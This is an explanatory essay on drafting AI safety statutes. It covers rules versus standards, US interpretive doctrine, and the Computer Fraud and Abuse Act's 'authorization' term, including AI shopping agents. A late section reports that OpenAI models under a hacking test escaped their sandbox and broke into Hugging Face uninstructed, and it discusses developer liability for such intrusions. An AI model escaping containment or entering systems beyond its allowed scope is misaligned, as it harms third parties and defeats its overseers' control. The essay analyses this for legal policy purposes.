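# Drafting AI safety statutes that courts and the public read as intended

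## Rules, standards and the ways a statute can be misread

A frontier AI statute places duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most such laws require a developer to write down how it manages catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to a public authority. Legislatures in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed or debated laws of this kind. Companies and their lawyers read them closely because fines depend on the wording. Regulators and judges read them when a dispute arises. Most voters learn about them from news stories, company statements and campaign material rather than from the text.

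Whether these readers understand a statute as the legislature intended depends partly on its drafting. The statute can state a duty as a fixed number or as a general instruction to be careful. It can define its key words or leave them to everyday usage. It also has to name a trigger, the fact that must occur before a duty, a penalty or a right to sue arises. Legal scholars worked out much of the theory behind these choices in the second half of the twentieth century, using speed limits, airline pilots and public parks as examples.

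### What "misread" can mean

Suppose a state requires AI developers to report any "serious malfunction" of a model within three days. Someone who complains that people misread this law could have any of the following in mind:

- A misreport, which is a statement that the enacted text contradicts. A newspaper writes that developers go to prison if they report late, when the only penalty is a fine.
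- A contested reading, which is one of two or more interpretations that the text can bear. The developer and the regulator disagree over whether a model "malfunctioned" when an outsider tricked it into deleting a hospital's files.
- A gap, which is a case that the law's purpose covers and its text, correctly read, does not. A model working exactly as designed helps a customer make a poison, and nobody has to report it.

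The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy. A drafter can settle a contested reading in advance with a better definition. A better definition does little against a misreport, since the text was already plain and the person misreporting it may never have read it. The most a drafter can do is put the penalty and the list of covered companies where a hurried reader will find them. A gap can exist even when every reader understands the statute perfectly, and only an amendment can fix it. Using these labels also avoids unfairly accusing a company of misreporting the law when it has adopted the narrowest reading the text supports, however much the law's sponsors dislike the result.

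*The governance misspecification problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a real gap in an arms control treaty. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a system that sent missiles along an orbital path and brought them down before they completed a circuit. The system complied with the treaty because an object is not in orbit until it has gone round once. It also let a Soviet strike evade the American early-warning network. The two governments did not agree on a ban that covered such missiles until 1979.

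### Vehicles in the park

The standard teaching example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined a law forbidding vehicles in a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but whether bicycles, toy cars and aeroplanes count is open to argument. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases.

Hart's ban is a rule, meaning a legal command whose content is largely fixed before anyone acts. The town council has already decided which fact matters, so the park keeper can stop a car at the gate without judging its noise or safety. The council could instead have banned any use of the park that unreasonably endangers or disturbs others. That would be a standard, a command whose content a judge or regulator largely works out afterwards. It might allow a slow, silent electric cart but prohibit a brass band.

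A law can be a rule and still be unclear. The ban on vehicles is a rule, but people can disagree about what counts as a vehicle. A standard against causing a disturbance would be fairly clear in a town where everyone agreed on what counts as one. Some laws also fall between the two forms, as a ban on "motor vehicles, except for good reason" would.

The council presumably banned vehicles as a proxy for something harder to write down. *The governance misspecification problem* shows that whether the ban is too broad or too narrow depends on what that is. If the council wanted to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the ban is too broad, because it also keeps out vehicles that emit none. It would be too narrow for stopping loud music, since most loudspeakers are not in vehicles.

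The compute threshold is a term of this kind in frontier AI laws. It is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model above which a law applies. A companion piece from the same institute, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, describes it as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and warns that a proxy for a proxy is especially likely to stop serving its purpose. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. The piece argues that leaving "frontier model" undefined would be worse, because some companies would comply with duties they did not have, others would unknowingly break duties they did have, and there would be litigation over the law's scope.

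President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used both a standard and a rule. One definition covered models that perform at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon. Another, for use until the Department of Commerce wrote a better one, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A developer could estimate the number of operations before training began, but two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a finished model posed a "serious risk".

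### What a rule costs and what it saves

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is an economic analysis of how much a legislature should settle in advance, and later writers on the subject still start from it. Under a rule, the legislature works out what the law requires of a given act before people act, whereas under a standard a judge or regulator does so afterwards.

A rule takes more work to draft than a standard, because a legislature that wants to name a number has to study the problem and then agree on the number. People who are about to act can then look up that number, whereas predicting what a judge will later call reasonable may take a lawyer, and some people will guess. If a dispute follows, the court must find the facts in either case, but under a standard it must also decide what the law requires. Kaplow added that people are more likely to comply when they can easily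 learn what the law requires, so a rule tends to shape behaviour more than a standard whose content is settled only after the event.

The legislature pays the drafting cost once, and everyone else pays the other costs each time a question comes up. A simplified version of the comparison therefore fits on one line. A rule is the cheaper choice when

n(s − e) > P

Here n is the number of times someone has to work out how the law applies, s is the saving in advice and court costs each time, e is the added cost of bad fit each time, and P is the extra cost of drafting the rule. A rule fits badly when the line it draws in advance catches harmless conduct or misses harmful conduct. Companies and judges can also misjudge what a standard requires, so e counts only the amount by which the rule's errors cost more than the standard's.

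Suppose a speed limit costs $2 million more to create than a law telling people to drive safely, because it requires traffic studies, hearings and signs. (All figures here are invented.) Drivers, police officers and courts in the area have to decide what speed is lawful 10 million times a year. Having a number saves them an average of 50 cents each time, since most of these decisions take a glance and a few take a hearing. The limit doesn't suit all conditions, and this costs 10 cents per decision, mainly by holding back careful drivers on empty roads. The net gain is 40 cents per decision, or $4 million a year, which covers the extra $2 million within six months.

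Now suppose a law covers five AI developers, and each has to ask four times a year whether its safety testing is adequate, which makes 100 questions over five years. A detailed testing protocol would cost $20 million more to write than a duty to test "adequately", because the science is unsettled and experts disagree. Each time the question came up, the protocol would save $150,000 in lawyers and consultants but cost $50,000 through poor fit. The net saving over five years would be $10 million, half the extra cost of writing the protocol, so the legislature should write the standard.

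The economic case for standards in frontier AI law is that very few companies can afford to train frontier models (California's SB 53, for one, covers only a small group), so n is small and an expensive rule has few chances to earn back its cost. That case is less certain than it looks, because n is the number of questions, and five companies can raise a great many. High stakes also increase both s and e. The table keeps P at $20 million and the period at five years, and varies the rest.

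| Five developers, five years | n | s | e | n(s − e) | Cheaper form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four questions a year each | 100 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $10 million | Standard |
| Monthly releases, four questions per release | 1,200 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $120 million | Rule |
| High stakes, tolerable fit | 100 | $600,000 | $200,000 | $40 million | Rule |
| High stakes, bad fit | 100 | $600,000 | $1,200,000 | −$60 million | Standard |

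With repeated releases, the rule has a strong advantage as long as the rule lasts. If the technology changes so fast that the legislature has to redo the protocol every year, P rises to $100 million and most of that advantage disappears.

High stakes can favor either a rule or a standard. They raise s, because companies spend more on advice and litigation when more depends on the answer, and because better compliance prevents larger harms. They also raise e. The $1.2 million in the last row is the cost of bad fit if, once in every thousand questions, the protocol allows a $1.2 billion accident that a standard would have stopped. Once e exceeds s, no number of questions makes the rule the better choice, and more releases only add to the loss. The argument over rules in AI safety is therefore largely about e. It depends on how often a test or threshold written today will allow something dangerous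 tomorrow, and nobody has a good estimate of how often that will happen.

When a court decides what a standard requires in one case, later parties can rely on the answer, and the standard slowly turns into something like a rule without further work by the legislature. That helps only if there are decided cases, and a handful of companies that settle their disputes will produce hardly any. Lower courts are also not always free to build on the cases that exist. Michael Coenen's *Rules Against Rulification* (2014) collects cases in which the US Supreme Court told lower courts to apply its standard without developing subsidiary rules under it.

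The other qualification is that the formula's n counts only people who must obey the law or apply it. It leaves out a voter deciding whether to support a bill, who also needs to find out what the bill requires and is worse off if it is misreported. Learning how ordinary people read legal text takes experiments, and the economic model has no way to include the results.

### Clarity, ease of application and fit

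Kaplow separated the question of when a law gets its content from the question of how detailed it is. A rule can be a single number or a hundred pages of tables. Colin Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, had already shown why that matters, with three ways of deciding when an airline pilot must stop flying:

1. No one may fly a commercial aircraft after turning sixty. (This was, in substance, the federal rule at the time.)
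2. No one may fly a commercial aircraft who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident.
3. No one may fly a commercial aircraft who falls into a disqualifying category in a set of tables combining age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

Diver judged such texts on transparency, accessibility and congruence, or more plainly, clarity, ease of application and fit. A text is transparent if its words have a well-defined and generally accepted meaning among the people it addresses. It is accessible if those people can apply it to a real situation without excessive effort, and congruent if the result matches the policy behind the law.

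The age limit is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds healthy pilots and may let some dangerous ones keep flying. The tables are clear and may fit the policy well, but they are laborious to apply. The "unreasonable risk" version looks better than it is. It is short and seems to need only one judgement, but that judgement may rest on as many separate inquiries as the tables contain. It also seems to match the policy exactly, but it does so only if pilots and judges understand "unreasonable" as the drafter did. Diver pointed out that if everyone in aviation took "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than sixty", the standard would be as clear as the age limit. Clarity therefore depends on whether readers share an understanding of the words, and nobody can measure it by inspecting the words alone.

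AI statutes borrow phrases such as "reasonable care" from areas of law where courts have spent generations defining them. "Reasonable care" has a settled meaning for car accidents but almost none for training a model.

Diver tried to draft a rule with all three virtues and gave up. The age limit for pilots could include an exception for deserving ones, but defining that exception raises the same problem. "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while a test of lifting 150 pounds and running five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. Adding a list of considerations to the standard, such as age, physical condition, alertness and experience, helps little because the list doesn't specify how much each one weighs. Legislators like such lists, which seem precise but leave the outcome about as open as before.

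Diver also sketched a way to measure the three qualities. A researcher would give a random sample of the law's audience a set of hypothetical cases and ask them to apply the text. The share of answers that agree with one another would measure clarity, the share that match the drafter's intended answers would measure fit, and the time people take would measure ease of application. Diver thought these measures expensive and imperfect. But it is useful to measure clarity and fit separately, because readers can agree unanimously on an answer the legislature never wanted, as happens in a gap.

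Several of Diver's generalisations about when rules should be precise are useful for AI law. Prohibitions on harmful conduct need more clarity than criteria for granting a licence, since a prohibition works by telling people in advance what to avoid. Rules on liability tend to be more precise than rules on the size of the penalty, because everyone has to consult the liability rule and only a few officials apply the penalty. Instructions to an agency's own staff can stay loose, because the staff share training and work under supervision. It seems fair to extend that last point to a small group of AI developers in constant contact with one regulator, as long as the regulator has enough staff to answer when they ask what a vague phrase means.

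Diver also observes that exact wording gets harder to agree on as more people must agree, so a body of many members will drift towards formulas like "unreasonable risk", which let everyone vote yes and argue about the meaning later. Readers should therefore be suspicious of any standard that comes out of a legislature, because they can't tell from the text whether the subject called for a standard or there weren't enough votes for a number.

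### Fairness, and who gets to decide

Fairness also bears on the choice between rules and standards. *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (Sullivan, 1992), a survey of how US Supreme Court justices divided over the two forms, sets out arguments on each side. Defenders of rules argue that they make officials treat like cases alike and keep them from favouring a party they find sympathetic. Defenders of standards reply that a rule often treats unlike cases alike, as when a mandatory retirement age of sixty removes fit pilots along with unfit ones. The two sides also disagree about discretion. Those who favour rules say an open-ended standard invites arbitrary or biased judgement. Those who favour standards say it obliges the judge to weigh what matters in the case and defend the result, whereas a rule would let the judge disclaim responsibility.

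In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Frederick Schauer (1991) thought that people overstate the usual argument for rules, which is that they bring certainty and predictability. He emphasized how rules allocate power. A police officer who may ticket anyone driving faster than 55 miles per hour measures speeds but has no say over which speed is unlawful or who deserves to be excused. An officer instructed to "ensure safe driving" decides both. The wording of the law therefore determines whether those decisions belong to the people who wrote it or to the officer.

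Schauer argued that a rule exists only to the extent that officials follow it even where it fits badly. A minimum driving age of sixteen rests on a generalisation about maturity that everyone knows is wrong for some fifteen-year-olds and some forty-year-olds. If an official may set the age aside whenever an applicant seems mature enough, it is only a rule of thumb, and the real law is "only responsible people may drive". Keeping the decision out of that official's hands means accepting bad results in some cases. Schauer did not think American courts accept such results without limit. In Schauer's account, judges presume that the rule governs, glance at the wider considerations, and depart from the rule only if something glaring turns up. An obvious objection is that judges cannot know whether the presumption fails without examining everything that might defeat it. Schauer tentatively answered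 that a quick look is psychologically possible and differs from a full inquiry.

In AI regulation, the developer is usually the first to interpret a standard. A company with a duty to take "appropriate" precautions decides what is appropriate, and its decision is final unless a regulator or court later reviews it. So although a standard formally gives discretion to judges, the regulated companies hold that discretion in practice to the extent that nobody checks their decisions.

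### A proposal to start with standards

That concern runs through *From Principles to Rules*, an early and detailed proposal for regulating frontier AI by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024). They use "principles" for what lawyers call standards. One example of a principle is that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. In their view, rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who does not yet know which behaviour would serve the goal, but they cost more to enforce.

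Schuett and colleagues take each safety requirement separately and ask first how specific it should be at most, then who should specify it. This order is sensible because the limit on detail depends on the state of knowledge, and nobody can usefully write a protocol for a test that does not exist yet. The remaining work can then be divided among those able to do it. A legislature can enact a general duty and leave a regulator to add detail, or let developers write their own procedures and have the regulator judge whether they are good enough. Schuett and colleagues applied the two questions to nine practices, including model evaluations, the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), reporting to government, and monitoring for misuse. They stress that the right level of detail can differ between requirements and change over time.

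For the field as a whole, they recommended that policymakers start mainly with principles, have regulators and outside parties closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. They expected the law to become more rule-based as knowledge improved. Their stated assumptions were that the risks are poorly understood and changing, and that many safety practices are immature. They also assumed that developers can cope with uncertainty and are best placed to improve safety practices, but have incentives that are out of line with the public interest. Finally, they assumed that regulators lack expertise and information but can still judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They conceded that anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules.

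Most of the assumptions correspond to terms in Kaplow's comparison. Immature practices make P large, changing risks make e large, and developers who can cope with uncertainty make s small. The assumption about incentives matches none of the terms, and it is the reason the proposal includes oversight. The proposal therefore needs both parts, but a legislature could easily enact only one. If it imposed a general duty to be safe without a regulator able to examine how companies respond, the developer's own reading of the duty would prevail by default. The weakest point in the argument may be the claim that a regulator too inexpert to write rules can still judge compliance with principles. The claim is plausible, since a diner can judge a meal without being able to write the recipe, but the regulator has no comparable evidence when a model's dangerous capability is hidden.

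### How US courts read the words

A drafter also has to anticipate how judges will read the statute. American courts begin with ordinary meaning, which is what a competent reader would take the words to mean in context, usually as of the time the legislature enacted the law. A definition in the statute normally displaces everyday usage. Many statutes also include a purpose clause, which judges use to choose between readings that the text leaves open, but seldom to override text that they find clear.

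A court may follow a clear definition even when the result is bad, and *The governance misspecification problem* describes a case about music players in which this happened. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, Congress required makers of digital recording devices to pay royalties, on the assumption that digital audio tape would soon be in every home. The Act's definition of a "digital musical recording" excluded anything stored on an object that also holds computer programs, and therefore anything on a hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, the appeals court held that the Act did not apply, because the Rio copied music from hard drives. The judges accepted that their decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but refused to stretch its wording, and the Act ceased to matter.

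Two doctrines give defendants extra protection when a law carries punishment. Under the rule of lenity, a court resolves real doubt about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, though many judges turn to it only after every other method of interpretation has failed. Under the vagueness doctrine, which is based on the constitutional guarantee of due process, a court can strike down a law that does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or that leaves police and prosecutors free to enforce it as they please. Courts apply the vagueness test less strictly to business regulation with civil penalties than to crimes. A drafter who writes "reasonable" into an AI statute backed only by fines therefore runs little risk that a court will void it for vagueness. Adding a prison term would increase that risk and give defendants an argument for the narrowest plausible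 reading of every disputed word.

From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal judges had to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that the agency administered. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. They may find the agency's view persuasive, but they do not have to defer to it merely because the text is ambiguous. The decision partly weakens the strategy of starting with standards and having a regulator fill them in. The strategy is still available, because the Court accepted that Congress can expressly give an agency power to define a term or settle details, within limits that judges enforce. A drafter who wants a regulator to update a compute threshold should write that power into the statute rather than rely on ambiguity. *Loper Bright* rests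 on a federal statute about federal agencies, so state courts reading state AI laws follow their own states' doctrines on deference.

Even an explicit definition may not settle what a statute covers. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the defendant was a microbiologist who had learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend. About two dozen times, Bond spread irritant chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob, causing a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged her under the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. That law defines a chemical weapon to include almost any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, unless the user has a peaceful purpose. Read literally, the definition covered Bond's chemicals.

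The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the conviction, and six justices did so by reading the statute narrowly. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for them that nobody would ordinarily describe what Bond did as using a chemical weapon, and that a court may consider the everyday meaning of a defined term when the definition reaches far beyond it. Much of the reasoning concerned federalism. States normally punish local assaults, and the majority wanted a clearer sign that Congress meant to take over that role. Justice Scalia objected that the definition clearly covered Bond's conduct and that the Court should have addressed the constitutional question instead.

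The Rio's makers benefited from a definition that was too narrow, and Bond escaped one that was too broad. Schauer had noticed the asymmetry behind such outcomes. An official who lets a guide dog into a restaurant despite a "No dogs allowed" sign seems to be doing something modest, while one who uses the sign to turn away a bear seems to be making new law. Schauer added that the difference depends on which mistakes by officials one fears more. The asymmetry suggests that a court is more likely to narrow an overly broad definition in an AI statute than to extend one that is too narrow. *Bond* also suggests that if a statute gives a dramatic name such as "catastrophic" to a broad class of events, a judge may ask whether the event in court deserved the name.

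## The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act: a key term that was never settled

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. Congress passed it in 1986, two years after a narrower computer-crime statute, because the old laws on theft and trespass worked badly against intruders who copied data and took nothing away. Its central offence depends on whether a person had "authorization" to access a computer or the information in it. Orin Kerr (2003), in *Cybercrime's Scope*, found that computer-crime statutes generally use the same test, so the problem with this word extends well beyond the CFAA.

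### An undefined word inside a definition

The Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Congress defined the second phrase as accessing a computer with permission and then using that access to get "information in the computer that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain".

Suppose a hospital lets a clerk open patient records to prepare bills, and the clerk opens a neighbour's record out of curiosity. The clerk is entitled to open that record, but not for that reason. A judge can't tell from the definition which of these facts matters. The Act also doesn't define "authorization", so a reader has to guess who can grant it and whether a written policy can limit it.

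The 1984 statute had been clearer. It covered people who used permitted access "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend", which plainly includes the curious clerk. Congress removed the reference to purpose in 1986. Over the years it also widened the provision, which at first protected only certain financial information and now protects information on practically any computer connected to the internet. Offenders face up to ten years in prison, and people who suffer damage or loss can sue under the Act.

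### How the appeals courts divided

By 2020, two people in different states could do much the same thing and only one of them would have committed this crime. In *United States v. Rodriguez* (2010), the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama upheld the conviction of a Social Security employee who had looked up acquaintances' records for personal reasons. In *United States v. Valle* (2015), the appeals court that covers New York threw out a police officer's conviction for searching a police database without a police purpose.

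The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, took both positions in one case. David Nosal had left a recruitment firm and persuaded former colleagues to download confidential information for a rival business. In 2011 a three-judge panel held that employees exceed authorized access when they break their employer's restrictions on computer use. A larger panel rejected that reading in 2012. Judge Alex Kozinski warned that the earlier reading would criminalize people who waste time online at work.

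### Van Buren and the word "so"

The dispute reached the Supreme Court in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), 35 years after Congress wrote the definition. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had asked Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo recorded the request and complained to the sheriff. The FBI then had Albo offer Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in the police database. Van Buren ran the search from a patrol car with valid credentials, knowing that department policy forbade personal use. A jury convicted him, and the trial judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

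The Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. Justice Barrett's majority opinion depended on the word "so" in "not entitled so to obtain". She read it as "in the manner already stated", and the only manner stated in the definition is using a computer that one may access. An employee who may open a folder on the office system therefore commits no crime under this provision by opening it for a bad reason, but does commit one by opening a folder that is closed to them, whatever the reason.

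The government thought "so" included any limit that an employer had clearly communicated. Under that reading, an employee who lawfully opened a file in the morning to prepare for a meeting could commit a federal crime by opening it again in the afternoon to help with a job application. Barrett objected that the statute contains no such limits for "so" to refer to. The government answered that Van Buren's reading made the word redundant. Barrett replied that without "so", someone who hacked into personnel files could argue in defense that the human resources office would have handed over paper copies.

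The majority conceded that the government "might have a point" if Congress had left the phrase "exceeds authorized access" undefined. But Congress had defined it, and the majority followed the definition. In *Bond*, the chemical weapons case, everyday meaning had helped the Court narrow a statutory definition. The majority refused to rely on everyday meaning here because doing so would have widened the crime beyond the definition.

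Barrett described the resulting test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a computer, and the same is true of each area inside it. The rest of the Act fits this test fairly well, because its definitions of "damage" and "loss" concern harm to data and systems, such as corrupted files, and Van Buren's search caused no such harm.

The majority also worried about everyday computer use. The government's reading would make it a federal crime for an employee to read the news on a work computer if the employer allows only business use. The same logic would seem to apply to websites, making it a crime to use a pseudonym on Facebook. Guilt would also depend on how an employer phrased its policy. An officer would commit a crime by breaking a ban on using a database for personal reasons, but not by breaking a ban on using *information from* the database for personal reasons.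 The broad reading would therefore have let employers and website owners decide what counts as a federal crime, which is Schauer's point about rules and power.

### The case for the dissent

Justice Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito. Thomas argued that whether people are "entitled" to do something normally depends on the circumstances. A valet may park a car but not take it for a joyride, and an employee may set off the alarm in a fire but not to delay a meeting. Property law has long treated people who exceed the owner's consent as wrongdoers, and Thomas saw no reason to think Congress had protected computer data less. Van Buren could use the database for police work but had no police reason for this search, so in Thomas's view he was not entitled to the record.

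On this view, "so" specifies which route to the information matters, but a person still needs proper grounds for taking it. Federal law already criminalises plenty of trivial conduct, and the intent requirement would protect some of the everyday computer users the majority worried about.

The dissent's reading fits the harm well. Someone with a valid password is often the person best placed to abuse a database, and an officer who sells a home address to a stalker does as much harm as an outsider who steals it. But the reading has no obvious limit that would keep it from criminalizing violations of any workplace computer policy. An intent requirement would not protect an employee who intentionally checks sports scores at work. That employee would have to rely on prosecutors' restraint, and the Justice Department's policy at the time was only that charges over broken terms of service "may not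 be warranted".

### What can close a gate

In a footnote, the majority declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates, or whether "limits contained in contracts or policies" count too. In another footnote, which Lawfare picked out, the majority suggests that the test might rest on authentication, such as a password check. This matters because if a sentence in a staff handbook can put a folder off limits, employers can use careful drafting to recreate much of what the government lost. Kerr, whose work Barrett cited five times, told the ABA Journal, in *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, that the decision "doesn't answer everything" but "answers a lot".

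The next major case concerned web pages that need no password. hiQ Labs collected data from public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which staff might leave. LinkedIn sent a letter ordering it to stop and moved to block it, but hiQ obtained an injunction against the blocking. The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the case in light of *Van Buren*, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit again sided with hiQ. It reasoned that visiting a public page requires no authorization, so doing so after a warning letter is probably not access "without authorization". The ruling was preliminary, and the judges noted that LinkedIn might have other claims, such as breach of contract. LinkedIn won on its contract claim later that year.

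The Justice Department also tightened its charging policy in 2022. Prosecutors may now charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if computer code or configuration, rather than a contract or workplace policy, divides the computer into permitted and forbidden areas. The Department also directs them not to charge good-faith security research. The policy goes further than *Van Buren* and answers, for federal prosecutors, the question the Court left open in its footnote. But it doesn't bind companies that sue under the Act, and a later administration can rewrite it. The Department kept its position that a clear written demand to stop, once received and understood, can end a person's authorization.

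### AI agents on other companies' websites

Such demands are central to the current litigation over AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. The leading precedent is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which users had given a start-up permission to enter their Facebook accounts. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the Ninth Circuit held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even when its users have agreed to it. The court also held that continuing after a written demand to stop violates the Act.

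Perplexity, an AI company, offers a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. Perplexity chose not to have the assistant identify itself to Amazon as an AI agent. Amazon sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, tried to block the assistant, and sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a district judge called the question close but followed *Power Ventures* and barred the assistant from the store. The appeals court paused that order within days, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

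On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit set the order aside without deciding whether Perplexity had authorization. It held that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the panel found that only the user's browser communicates directly with Amazon's servers, and that Perplexity's servers do not. It also found that the user gains entry with the assistant's help, rather than Perplexity gaining entry by using the assistant as its own tool. The assistant could not be the intruder either, because it "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The panel added that the rule of lenity supported the same conclusion.

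After decades of argument about "authorization", the panel decided the case on the meaning of "access", which the Act doesn't define either. The *Power Ventures* court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook. The panel left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the assistant in a way that amounts to entering Amazon's servers. It also left Amazon free to restrict its own users through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asked what the ruling means for those users, whom Amazon might now sue instead of Perplexity.

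The ruling's weakness is that it makes liability depend on where the software runs. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu points out that AI companies are moving agents off users' computers and onto their own. The same purchase might then count as access by the user with one product and by the company with another. Wu would instead presume that an agent carrying out its user's task has the user's permission to enter, unless the platform shows that the agent's provider was using the visit for its own ends. This test is closer to what people care about, but it is harder to apply because the platform never sees what the user asked for.

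On September 10, the full appeals court refused Amazon's request to rehear the case (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint alleges that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from its own servers contradicts. The August ruling depended closely on how the assistant communicates, so new evidence on that point could change the result.

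### When nobody told the model to break in

Perplexity's assistant did what its users asked, but in July 2026 OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models had instructions to hack, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stresses that nobody had told them to enter another company's servers. Can a statute that requires a person to access a computer "intentionally" apply to the developer in such a case?

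Two parts of the offence look easy to prove, because Hugging Face had given no permission and there was no outside user to whom a court could attribute the access, as the Ninth Circuit did with Perplexity's customers. Intent is harder to prove. If a human security tester had deliberately entered Hugging Face's systems, prosecutors could have charged the tester, and probably the employer too, since US law often attributes to a company the crimes that employees commit on the job. When a model strays into those systems, there may be no human whose intent prosecutors can use.

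In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) see a way round this in a clause of the Act that punishes recklessness. They argue that a developer may be disregarding a known risk by switching off a model's safeguards, telling it to exploit software flaws and leaving it some connection to the internet. But the clause applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage", so the access must still be intentional even if the damage is only reckless. A civil suit faces the same obstacle, because the plaintiff's loss has to result from a violation of the Act.

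The closest precedent for prosecuting a developer over a model's escape is *United States v. Morris* (1991), which upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose self-copying program spread across the early internet and crashed machines. Robert Morris hadn't meant to crash anything, but he had written the program to get into other people's computers, whereas a developer that puts a model in a sandbox is trying to keep it out of them. The precedent would be more useful against a developer that had watched its models escape and then ran the same test again without changes, because criminal law sometimes treats a result as intended when the person knew it was practically certain.

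Cohen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no court had yet ruled on how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. President Trump had signed an order in June telling the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but an executive order can't remove an element of a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably has a gap here, at least for the first accidental intrusion by a developer's AI system. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* also identifies a possible gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, and asks whether recklessly releasing a system that can do such harm should be an offence.

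### How the term scores, and a possible replacement

"Authorization" is an unclear term. Experienced judges split over its meaning for a decade, and *Van Buren* settled only part of the disagreement. The term is easy to apply when someone steals a password, but hard when the answer depends on a staff handbook or on which company's server sent a request. The broad reading covers too much, including people who pay personal bills at work, and the narrow reading covers too little, since it excludes an officer who sells police records. Neither deals well with an AI model that breaks into a computer without being asked to.

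A legislature starting again could write something like this:

> "Access without authorization" means entering a computer, or an area of one, that a password or other technical control restricts to approved users, without approval from its operator or from an account holder for whom the person is acting. Violating a contract, a policy, or a limit on the purpose of access or the software used is not enough. A person "intentionally accesses" a computer through an automated system if the person directs the system to enter it, or runs the system while consciously disregarding a substantial risk that it will enter computers without authorization.

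With "exceeds authorized access" deleted, since the new definition already covers closed areas inside a computer, the disputed cases would come out as follows.

| Dispute | Result in court | Result under the new definition |
|---|---|---|
| *Rodriguez*, *Valle*, *Nosal* (2012) and *Van Buren*: misuse of permitted access | Courts split until 2021, then no violation | No violation |
| *hiQ*: copying public pages after a warning | Probably no violation | No violation |
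| *Power Ventures*: entering accounts with users' permission after a warning | Violation | No violation while acting for the users |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity*: an agent shopping for a user | Probably no violation, because of where the software ran | No violation while acting for the user, wherever the software runs |
| A model under test breaks into an outside company | Undecided | Violation if the developer consciously disregarded a substantial risk |

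The definition has drawbacks. Van Buren would not be guilty under it, so a legislature that wants to punish officials who sell records would need a separate offence that mentions purpose, as the 1984 statute did. Lawyers would argue over when an agent is "acting for" an account holder, especially if the agent's provider also keeps the data. The definition's last sentence identifies who might be liable for a runaway model, but it is a standard, so a jury would still have to decide how much risk the developer saw and ignored. The threat of prison for recklessness might also deter companies from running the tests that reveal what their models can do. A cautious drafter could limit that provision to civil suits, where a developer who misjudged the standard would risk damages but not prison.

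## Automatic diallers and video rentals: definitions tied to one technology

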